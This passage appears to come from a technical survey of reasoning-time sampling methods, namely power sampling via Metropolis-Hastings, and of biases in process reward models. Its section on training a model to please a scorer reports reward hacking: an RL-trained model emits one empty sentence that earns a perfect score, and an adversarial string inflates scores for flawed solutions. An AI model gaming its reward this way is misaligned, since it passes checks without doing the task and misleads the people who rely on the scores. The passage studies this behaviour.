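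This result seems to conflict with Giannone and colleagues' finding that flatter probabilities help, but differences between the tests may explain it. Golowich and colleagues measured the accuracy of a random finished solution, which variety does little to improve directly. Giannone and colleagues picked the best of the finished solutions, so variety gave them more to choose from. They also used AIME problems, whose solutions have about ten times as many steps as those in MATH500, so an early scoring mistake can affect many more later steps.

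## Accepting revisions by likelihood or energy

Step rejection and particle filtering depend on often unreliable scores for unfinished reasoning. Revision methods instead compare a text with a rewrite of it. The best-known one uses only the generator's own probabilities.

### Energy and the acceptance rule

An *energy* function gives every text $x$ a number $E(x)$, with lower numbers for preferred texts. It defines a probability distribution over all possible texts:

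$$\pi(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_{x'} e^{-E(x')}.$$

A text whose energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable under $\pi$. The usual energy is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x)$, where $p$ is the generator's probability for the text. With that choice, $\pi$ is the generator's own distribution. Multiplying the energy by a number above 1 widens the energy differences between texts, which concentrates $\pi$ on the most likely ones.

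No program can draw from $\pi$ directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{3000}$ texts of 600 tokens. The *Metropolis–Hastings* algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, gets around this by comparing two texts at a time. From the current text $x$, the program proposes a rewrite $x'$ with probability $q(x'\mid x)$ and accepts it with probability

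$$A=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,q(x\mid x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x'\mid x)}\right).$$

The unknown $Z$ cancels. The $q$ terms keep texts that the generator proposes often from appearing too often in the results. If a rewrite is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, only the energies matter. The program then always accepts a rewrite with lower energy, and accepts one whose energy is higher by $\Delta E$ with probability $e^{-\Delta E}$, which is 37% for a rise of 1 and 5% for a rise of 3. If the two are not equally likely, a rewrite may have to lower the energy by some margin before acceptance is certain. After a rejection, the program keeps the old text and tries another rewrite, whereas plain rejection sampling has no old text to keep.

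Accepting worse drafts at the right rate makes the program hold each text in proportion to its target probability. Suppose there are only two texts, with target probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the program always proposes switching to the one it doesn't currently hold. It accepts every move to the more probable text and a quarter of the moves to the less probable one. In the long run it holds the more probable text 80% of the time, because moves in the two directions then balance ($0.8\times0.25=0.2\times1$). A program that never accepted a less probable text would reach the more probable one and stay there.

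With more texts, the same rule lets the program move away from a solution that is better than its close variants but worse than a very different one.

### Likelihood raised to a power

In October 2025, Karan and Du introduced power sampling, which uses this rule. Their target distribution is proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, which corresponds to an energy of $-\alpha\log p(x)$, and they set $\alpha=4$ in the main tests. At that setting, a solution twice as likely as another under the generator is 16 times as likely under the target. The method depends on the generator's likelier solutions being correct more often.

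Lowering the sampling temperature to $1/\alpha$ raises the probability of each next token to the power $\alpha$ and renormalises at every position, which differs from raising the probability of the whole text to that power. Karan and Du show the difference with two-token texts made of the letters a and b. The texts aa, ab, ba and bb have relative weights of 0, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25, and $\alpha=2$.

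- Low temperature squares the total weight behind each first letter. That is $0.40^2=0.16$ for a and $0.50^2=0.25$ for b, so 61% of texts begin with b.
- The power target squares each whole text and then adds. That is $0.16$ for a and $0.25^2+0.25^2=0.125$ for b, so only 44% begin with b.

The letter b is the more likely start, but it leads to two less likely texts, while a leads to the most likely one. In general, the power distribution's probability for a next token is the low-temperature probability multiplied by a factor for what can follow, then renormalised. This factor is the sum of the completions' probabilities, each raised to the power $\alpha$. It is 1 after a, where the next letter is certain, and $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$ after b. Computing it for real text would require summing over every possible completion. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model to imitate the power distribution,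 which avoids the sampling when the model answers.

### Writing and revising in blocks

Karan and Du's program grows a solution in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. The generator extends the text by one block, at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the generator rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program accepts or rejects the rewrite by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.
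4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, it moves on to the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

An early mistake stays open to revision, because a later cut can still fall before it.

The acceptance rule takes a simple form if the generator writes the rewrites at its ordinary temperature. The shared beginning cancels, and so does one of the $\alpha$ factors of likelihood:

$$A=\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right).$$

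Log-probabilities are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A rewrite that is 0.5 nats less likely than the old text has 61% of its probability, and with $\alpha=4$ the program accepts it with probability $e^{-3\times0.5}$, or 22%. If the rewrite is 5 nats less likely, the chance of acceptance is about one in three million.

Karan and Du's rewrites come from the generator at a temperature of 1/4, which changes the rule. Let $z_t=\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<t})^\alpha$ be the number by which low-temperature sampling divides at position $t$. The likelihoods then cancel completely, leaving

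$$A=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\prod_t z_t(x')}{\prod_t z_t(x)}\right),$$

with the products taken over the rewritten part. Where the generator is certain of the next token, $z_t$ is 1. Where two tokens are equally likely, it is $2\times(1/2)^4=1/8$. If a rewrite passes through one more fifty-fifty choice than the old text and is otherwise the same, the program accepts it one time in eight. The low temperature already favours likely tokens, so the acceptance step only has to penalise routes on which the generator was unsure.

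The two-letter example confirms this. Low-temperature sampling starts 61% of texts with b. The program accepts every proposed move from a text starting with b to one starting with a, but only half the moves in the other direction, so the share starting with b settles at 44%.

### What the sampler adds to low temperature

Karan and Du compared ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling, power sampling, and the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table gives percentage accuracy. The last column shows the share of low-temperature sampling's errors that power sampling removed.

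| Generator | Problems | Ordinary | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 | 21% |
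| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 | 6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 35% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 | 10% |

In the first row, accuracy rises by 25.2 points over ordinary sampling, which removes half the errors. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, accounts for 19.4 of those points, and proposing and rejecting rewrites adds the other 5.8. The largest advantage over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, is mostly due to a training run that made the model worse at programming.

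A replication supports the mathematics result but weakens those for coding and science. In *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) averaged eight runs of the same sampler. For the same three models, its average gain over low-temperature sampling was 4.6 points on MATH500, compared with 5.5 in the original, and 3.1 points on HumanEval, compared with 10.2. On GPQA, the original gain of 4.1 points became a loss of 0.5. Much of the change on HumanEval comes from a higher baseline, since low temperature alone gave Qwen2.5-7B 64.3% in the replication and 52.4% in the original.

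The sampler doesn't need fine tuning of either $\alpha$ or the number of rewrites per block. Karan and Du found that accuracy on MATH500 changed little for any $\alpha$ of 2 or more. Two rewrites per block raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points over none. Going from two to ten added at most about another 3 to 4 points, and more than ten made little difference. The sampler also preserved more variety in its outputs than reinforcement learning did. With many attempts per problem, the share of MATH500 problems it solved at least once matched the original model's, while the trained model's share levelled off lower.

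### The token cost

When the text is $kB$ tokens long, a random cut leaves half of it to rewrite on average. With $N$ rewrites per block, blocks of $B$ tokens and a final length of $T$, the tokens generated per token of the finished solution are about

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T/B} N\,\frac{kB}{2}\;\approx\;\frac{NT}{4B}=\frac{10\times679}{4\times192}=8.84.$$

Here 679 is the average length, in tokens, of the sampler's MATH500 solutions. The approximation is loose for solutions this short. A 679-token solution has four stages, ending at 192, 384, 576 and 679 tokens. Rewriting half the text ten times at each stage generates 9,155 tokens, or 13.5 times the solution's length. Writing the solution initially adds another 679 tokens.

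The multiple also grows with length, because longer solutions have more blocks and each rewrite is longer. By the same formula, a solution that fills the 3,072-token limit requires generating 40 times as many tokens as an ordinary pass.

### Harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the sampler on AIME problems in October 2026. They used Karan and Du's settings for $\alpha$ and the number of rewrites, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They compared the sampler with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives percentage accuracy.

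| Generator | Problems | Greedy | Sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling and ordinary sampling both averaged 15.1% over the four rows, and greedy decoding averaged 18.3%. The greedy figures come from single runs on 30 problems, where one problem changes a run's score by 3.3 points, so the gap may not be real. Even so, there is no sign that power sampling helps enough to justify its extra computation.

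The sampler also made the solutions less usable. The share of AIME solutions without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition is easy to predict, so it barely lowers a solution's likelihood, and the acceptance rule has no separate penalty for it.

On MATH500, the sampler scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Over eight runs, the sampler solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

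In a further test, Zhang and colleagues let the base model write but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. Using the base model's own first choice at the same positions, after the same opening word, recovered much less. Part of what training adds therefore seems to be choices that the base model ranks lower, and the sampler makes those choices rarer by raising the base model's probabilities to a power.

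Some of the evidence on competition problems is positive. On AIME 2026, with 64 runs per problem, Zhou and colleagues found gains of 1.2 to 3.1 points over low-temperature sampling for all five of their models. The largest gain, from 6.4% to 9.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base, removed only about 3% of the errors. They allowed about 6,100 tokens and did not test greedy decoding.

Results are also mixed for models that have already had reasoning training. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 55.1% with power sampling and 44.8% with low-temperature sampling on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On MATH500, the model scored 83.5% with power sampling and 85.1% with low-temperature sampling.

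### Sampling or hill-climbing

The Metropolis–Hastings guarantee holds only after enough steps, and ten rewrites per block are few. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) compared 400-step chains with a program that only moves towards higher likelihood. As $\alpha$ grew, the chains stopped exploring and behaved much like that program. The log-likelihoods of two rewrites of a block can differ by tens of nats, so the rule comes close to accepting only likelier rewrites, almost regardless of $\alpha$. This would explain why Karan and Du's accuracy barely changed above $\alpha=2$.

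Talwar and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the likelihood ratio outweighing the proposal correction. That can't be the whole explanation for rewrites at a temperature of $1/\alpha$, where the likelihoods cancel. But confidently written text is usually also likely, so the result may be similar.

Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng (2026), in *PreSTO*, calculated acceptance probabilities for Qwen3.5-9B on seven problem sets. In 67% to 95% of cases, depending on the set, the probability was above 99% or below 1%. The theory depends on sometimes keeping a worse draft by chance, which seems to be uncommon in practice.

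If the sampler mainly finds likely text, a simpler search might work as well. Talwar and colleagues sampled many drafts in parallel at low temperature. At regular intervals, they kept the likeliest partial drafts and replaced the rest with copies of them. This search largely reproduced the gains of *Power-SMC* (2026), which applies particle filtering to the power target and weights partial solutions by the generator's own probabilities.

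Selecting among finished drafts is less effective. At matched token budgets, Zhou and colleagues' improved sampler was compared with best-of-*n*, which returned the draft with the highest average log-likelihood. The sampler won all six comparisons when best-of-*n* used ordinary drafts, and five of six when it used low-temperature drafts. The benefit apparently comes from steering towards likely text while the solution is still short enough to redirect.

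Talwar and colleagues also tested whether the power distribution is a worthwhile target by fine-tuning models to match it much more closely than the samplers do. These models were more accurate than low-temperature sampling only for some combinations of model and task, where the model was already fairly good at the task.

### Why it can spoil a majority vote

Drafts sampled from the power distribution can produce worse answers by vote even when each draft is better on average. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, replaced the eight ordinary drafts in a vote with eight from power sampling at $\alpha=4$. Scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points.

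Suppose a generator can reach the right answer through three different solutions, each with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer through one solution with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is spread thinly over other texts. In ordinary sampling, the right answer is twice as likely as the wrong one. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power gives each correct solution a weight of 0.0016 and the wrong one a weight of 0.0081, so the wrong answer now gets 63% of the votes. This happens because the power target shifts weight toward the most likely single solution, even though a vote depends on the total for each answer.

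The same exponent also has very different effects on different problems. Setting $\alpha=4$ multiplies the odds in favor of the likelier of two solutions by 20 if their log-probabilities differ by 1 nat, and by $10^{13}$ if they differ by 10 nats. On a problem with wide gaps, one solution gets nearly all the weight.

Yang and colleagues' remedy keeps the ordinary drafts and weights each one's vote by its likelihood rank among drafts for the same problem. The weight stops growing near the top of the ranking. This method reversed the losses and beat an unweighted vote over the same number of drafts.

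### Revising at uncertain points

A uniformly random cut usually lands in the middle of routine work. If a 600-token proof commits to its method at token 10, only one cut in 60 falls early enough to change it. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut where the generator's uncertainty has just increased. They measure uncertainty at position $t$ by the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$h_t=-\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<t})\log p(v\mid x_{<t}),$$

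and choose each position with probability proportional to $\max(0,\,h_t-h_{t-1})^4$. The acceptance rule includes a correction for the uneven choice, so the target stays the same.

To check that these positions matter, they generated 16 new endings from points with large rises in entropy and 16 from points with small ones. The ratio of distinct final answers to endings was 63% for the large rises and 47% for the small ones. They also prove that, in a simplified model, the number of rewrites needed grows with the number of real decisions in a solution if the cuts are made at large rises in entropy, but can grow with the solution's length in tokens if the cuts are random. The proof assumes that entropy rises only at decisions and that all lines of reasoning are about equally likely.

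With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method raised accuracy on MATH500 from 73.1% with random cuts to 79.0%, a 22% reduction in errors. Accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B rose from 67.4% to 71.9%. The other three models gained between 0.1 and 0.7 points.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy mainly to save time. Its program skips blocks where the generator's entropy never gets very high, which can be more than half the blocks on HumanEval. In the others, it cuts shortly before a high-entropy token and generates five rewrites at once. It picks one with a probability based on how well that rewrite fits the target, then accepts or rejects it. The program only approximates the power distribution because it leaves out the correction for uneven cuts.

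Guo and colleagues report results for two versions of their method. The faster version rewrites only within the current block and ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original sampler on HumanEval. The more accurate version can cut the text anywhere. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 75.8% on MATH500, where it ran between 1.1 and 4.5 times as fast as the original. That score is the best of four thresholds in single runs. Over eight runs at the lower thresholds, both versions were significantly more accurate than the original sampler on MATH500 and about equal to it on HumanEval and GPQA.

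### Several chains and prefetched rewrites

Theodoropoulos and colleagues run several chains side by side, each with a different $\alpha$. Chains with a low $\alpha$ accept more varied text, and chains with a high $\alpha$ hold on to likely text. At intervals, neighbouring chains may swap their solutions, with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ e^{(\alpha_{\text{high}}-\alpha_{\text{low}})\,(\log p(x_{\text{low}})-\log p(x_{\text{high}}))}\right),$$

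where $x_{\text{low}}$ is the text in the chain with the lower $\alpha$. If the exploring chain has found the likelier text, the swap always happens. It takes almost no computing, since both likelihoods are already known.

The experiment used Qwen3-8B and compared a set of chains with swaps to two controls: a single chain with enough extra rewrites to match the total tokens, and the same set of chains without swaps. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

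| Problems | One longer chain | Several chains, no swaps | Several chains with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| GPQA | 59.1 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.9 | not tested | 58.4 |

Swapping removed 2% to 17% of the errors that remained with one longer chain. On the two AIME sets, which have 60 problems in total, the effect of swapping amounts to one problem. Because the chains run in parallel, four of them took only 3% longer than one in a timing test, but they needed 3.7 times the peak memory for stored text.

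The same team found a fault in the original program. Once a solution has ended, a rewrite cannot run past the current ending, so revision can shorten a solution but never lengthen it. The exact rule would reject a rewrite that shortens the solution, because the reverse move is impossible, but the program can accept it. The team's version always lets a rewrite run to the full length limit.

Particle filtering also runs in parallel, but its population can collapse to copies of a few partial solutions. With 64 partial solutions and $\alpha=4$, Talwar and colleagues found that the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each round of copying, and the final solutions had only six distinct beginnings among them. This collapse may hurt most on long problems. In Theodoropoulos and colleagues' tests on AIME with Qwen3-4B, *Power-SMC* scored 61.7%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary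 sampling.

Jiang and colleagues speed up the original sampler without changing its results. The original accepts or rejects each rewrite before generating the next. But if the next cut falls earlier in the text than the current one, the next rewrite starts from the same prefix whether or not the current rewrite is accepted, so the generator can produce both together. Their program generates up to 20 such rewrites in one batch, then applies the usual acceptance rule to them in order. Across five models and seven problem sets, the median speed was 1.71 times the original. The method generates more tokens in total because some of the rewrites go unused.

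### Outside rewards and learned energies

The acceptance rule also works with an outside scorer. If $r(x)$ is a reward and the target is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, rewrites drawn from the generator make the likelihoods cancel, and the rule becomes

$$A=\min\left(1,\ e^{(r(x')-r(x))/\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the program accepts a rewrite whose reward is 0.1 lower with probability 37%. A small $\beta$ makes the program keep the highest-scoring text, so the scorer's mistakes can affect the result much as they do in best-of-*n*. QUEST, a 2024 machine translation method by Faria and colleagues, also belongs to this family. According to Karan and Du, it repeatedly rewrites a text and accepts or rejects each rewrite by expected reward.

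A developer can also train a model to output the energy. The Energy Outcome Reward Model, from 2025, gives each finished solution an energy and ranks the solutions by it. This amounts to best-of-*n* with a differently trained scorer, so it rejects every draft except the top-ranked one.

Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently*, use a learned energy to adjust reasoning without rejecting any of it. A small assistant model first produces a few "thoughts" as vectors of numbers instead of words. A small network assigns an energy to each vector $l$, and the program moves the vector downhill three times with some random noise $\xi$ added:

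$$l \leftarrow l-\eta\,\nabla_l E(l)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi.$$

Here $\nabla_l E$ is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the move. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, has no acceptance test, so the program keeps every move. The main model then reads the adjusted vectors and writes its solution in words.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K was 85.3% with the energy and 81.0% with the same kind of hidden reasoning without it, a 22% reduction in errors. The difference disappeared when both methods took a majority vote over ten solutions (90.5% with the energy and 90.6% without). When Qwen3-8B wrote one solution per question, the gain was about a percentage point or less on four of five test sets and 11 points on the fifth, AQuA, a set of algebra questions.

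## Whether scorers reward fluent text over sound reasoning

A rule that scores drafts by likelihood favours predictable text by design, and a trained scorer may unintentionally do something similar. In its training data, correct reasoning tends to come with features such as standard phrasing, a tidy layout and a confident tone. A scorer that responds to those features will do well on that data, but filtering will then select drafts that have them, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

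This worry contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **Scores move with style.** The test is to reword a solution, leave its content alone and compare the scores.
- **Scores miss logical faults.** The test is to put a fault into a solution and keep the style.
- **Selection makes the outcome worse.** The test is to compare the selected drafts with a random draft or a majority vote.

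A scorer can respond strongly to style and still improve the outcome. Suppose a draft's score is the sum of its quality and its polish, which are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If the scorer measured only quality, picking the highest-scoring of eight drafts would raise quality by 1.42 standard deviations on average. Because polish makes up half the score's variance, the actual gain is $1.42/\sqrt{2}$, or 1.0. Style does real damage when better style goes with lower quality among the highest-scoring drafts, for instance because the wrong drafts sound more confident.

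### Rewording solutions and corrupting them

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested the first two claims on PRMs. They took solutions from ProcessBench, had GPT-4o alter the solutions or the problems in eight ways, and measured how far the scores moved. Four of the changes left the reasoning intact, while the other four should have lowered the score. One of these four paired a solution about the distance Jeff walks to work with a question about the length of a rope. Another added an unfounded assumption, such as that two unknown numbers are both greater than 20.

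The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the Qwen team's 7B PRM and an open PRM from Skywork.

| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
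| Invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Harmless changes moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. The results for harmful changes are less clear, partly because the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent. According to the main text, the Skywork PRM reliably gave lower scores to solutions to a different question, typically by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly did not. But in the appendix averages given above, the Qwen PRM's scores fell more. A typical fall of 0.8 doesn't fit an average of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so one set of figures is probably wrong. Either way, at least one of the PRMs gave high scores to many solutions that answered the wrong question.

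The scores for solutions with invented assumptions are also hard to interpret, because the two PRMs measure different things. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of a correct final answer and uses the last step's score for the whole solution. The Qwen PRM looks for the first wrong step and uses the lowest step score. If no later step uses the invented assumption, the answer is still right, and Skywork's score should hardly change.

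Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning is broader than their results support. A solution stays just as fluent when the numbers in the question change, yet the Qwen PRM lowered its score by 0.85. The small effect of rewording solutions also counts against the conclusion, but less than it seems to, because language models wrote both the originals and the rewrites, so both were fluent. Testing a correct solution in clumsy prose would have been more informative.

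### Training a model to please a scorer

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with reinforcement learning, using the score from a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward. With Skywork's smaller, 1.5B PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's headline result, scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines these two runs.

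The model trained on the Qwen PRM had learned to write only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a scorer that looks for the first wrong step has nothing to penalize. The Skywork run produced long, elaborate, incorrect solutions. Accuracy in that run was near zero from the start, so the run shows that the score could rise without any improvement in reasoning, but not that training damaged a capable model.

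To measure how much of the increase in Skywork's score came from style, the researchers had GPT-4o reword the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The researchers call the remaining 57% the content component, but with accuracy this low, most of it can't be better reasoning either.

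Rewording lowered scores far more here than in the first test, where Skywork's scores fell by 0.02. Training had presumably favoured the particular phrasings that this PRM overrates. The PRM was also smaller than the 7B version in the first test, and smaller ones seem easier to exploit. A string of text optimised to raise the scores of flawed solutions worked very well on Skywork's 1.5B PRM, slightly on its 7B PRM and not at all on the Qwen PRM.

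Choosing among a few drafts favors high-scoring text much less strongly than training does. Best-of-*n* can make a draft at most *n* times as likely as it was under the generator. If a generator writes nothing but the empty opening sentence once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-8 returns it at most eight times in 100,000, whereas training made it the standard output. Step rejection can have a larger effect because it compounds. With up to eight drafts per step, each step can become up to eight times as likely, so a particular 20-step solution can become up to $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, times as likely. No real scorer comes near that limit, but the training results are more relevant to long solutions filtered at every step than to a choice among eight finished ones.

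### How many wrong steps get through

The evidence that scorers miss faults is stronger. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) splits the PRMBench results into correct and wrong steps. GPT-4o wrote the faults into correct solutions, so the wrong steps read much like the right ones. The table shows the percentage of steps each scorer judged correctly.

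| Scorer | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B, which writes an analysis first | 83.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| GenPRM-7B, which writes an analysis first | 52.3 | 73.9 |

The Qwen PRM accepted 69% of the wrong steps, and GenPRM rejected almost half of the correct ones. GenPRM's overall score here is 50.5, compared with 67.4 in the GPRM paper, so its results may depend on how the researchers ran it.

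Agrawal and colleagues trace the scorers' leniency to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. The standard loss is calculated for each step separately, so an unsure scorer does better on average by approving. A scorer trained mostly on correct steps would therefore lean towards approval even if it had no preference for fluent text.

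A scorer that overrates all text equally does no harm in best-of-*n*, which only compares scores. It does harm methods that accept steps above a fixed threshold, though raising the threshold can partly offset this. A scorer that prefers certain kinds of text is worse, because it changes the ranking, and no threshold can correct that.

### Whether selection makes answers worse

The clearest case of harm comes from questions that require looking up facts. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions by alternating between reasoning and searching Wikipedia. They sampled 128 solutions per question and used two existing PRMs to choose among them, the Qwen team's mathematics PRM and VersaPRM, which was trained on several subjects. They scored the answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer.

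With both PRMs, best-of-*n* gave worse answers as the number of drafts grew from 1 to 128, and it often did worse than majority voting on all three sets of questions. Kim and colleagues explain that these PRMs check whether the steps follow from one another but not whether the retrieved documents support them. So a draft that reasons soundly from a made-up fact can get a very high score, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such a draft.

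That explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only the decline. Transcripts full of search queries and documents are also unlike most of these PRMs' training data, so their scores may have been unreliable. Both explanations predict the same curve. Counting how many of the chosen drafts contained unsupported claims would help tell them apart.

In a more familiar setting, a preference for certain patterns seems compatible with better answers. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and another on programming. They compared the answers each PRM selected by measuring similarity in which of a language model's weights the answers activate. The similarity between mathematics and programming answers rose from 26.75 before selection to 30.95 after it. The researchers infer that the PRMs prefer familiar reasoning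 patterns, and they give an example in which passages of rethinking got higher scores.

This is thin evidence of a bias. The similarities have no error estimates, and correct answers may resemble one another more than wrong ones do, in which case any good scorer would raise the measured similarity. Selecting programs with the PRM trained on mathematics also beat majority voting in 11 of 12 combinations of generator and benchmark. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on LiveCodeBench, it raised accuracy from 15.6% to 22.6%, which removed 8% of the errors. If these PRMs do reward familiar patterns, those patterns are probably more common in correct programs.

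### Length, jargon and vagueness

Researchers have studied style more thoroughly in preference models, which score chat answers by how much people would like them. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Four reward models and three judge models chose between the answers, and three people judged each pair.

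The models chose the version with the exaggerated feature more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The results varied widely by feature. Reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but most people also preferred lists, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Judge models chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

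The reward model seems to turn small imbalances in its training data into stronger preferences. When only one of two answers in the training data used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, features such as jargon had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward model's choices.

These effects were measured on chat answers rather than proof steps, so their sizes don't apply to PRMs. Vagueness is the feature most likely to matter for reasoning, because a vague statement is hard to prove wrong. The empty sentence that the Qwen PRM scored 1.0 is an extreme example. A step such as "we now simplify the expression" could pass a check for errors without advancing the solution.

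Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. Language models tend to rate their own writing above that of other models, and part of this preference remains after researchers account for differences in quality. In ordinary best-of-*n*, every draft comes from the same model, so an equal bonus for each draft doesn't change the ranking. The bias could change the result when the pool includes drafts from several models or from people.

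Current models also have trouble judging quality where no answer key exists. Baig, Joren and Benton built TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Frontier models were right between 41% and 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. With only 92 pairs, even the best result, from Anthropic's Fable 5, is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test doesn't show that polished writing misled the models, but models that judge quality this poorly have little to offset any preference for polished writing.

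### When likelihood is the score

Likelihood-based acceptance scores text by how predictable it is, so it favors predictable wording as well as predictable reasoning. Suppose a generator would begin a sentence with "Therefore" ten times as often as with "It follows that", and the rest of the text is equally likely after either. With $\alpha=4$ and rewrites sampled at the ordinary temperature, the program accepts a change from the first phrase to the second with probability $(1/10)^3$, or one in a thousand. It would treat a correct but unusual reasoning step the same way.

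Power sampling favours text to which the generator assigns high probability. This helps when the generator's usual text is also its most accurate, which would explain why the method raises accuracy on MATH500 but has little or no effect on harder problems in some tests. It does nothing to prevent repetition, and a generator's confidence can be unrelated to correctness, as in Korman's GSM8K tests.

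### Training on matched pairs

One remedy is to train the scorer on pairs of texts that differ in soundness but are otherwise as similar as possible. In PRISM, Agrawal and colleagues train the PRM to score a correct step higher than a wrong step that follows the same prefix, using the same pairwise loss as Self-Step Rejection. Human labels in PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers raised this to about 220,000 without new labels by also using later steps of a solution as wrong choices for earlier points. In the cookie problem, for example, "96 ÷ 16 = 6" is true, but it is the wrong step to write before working out that there are 96 cookies.

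Starting from the Qwen team's 7B PRM, the researchers measured these changes on PRMBench:

| Training | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Correct steps rejected (%) | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 69.3 | 4.3 | 65.5 |
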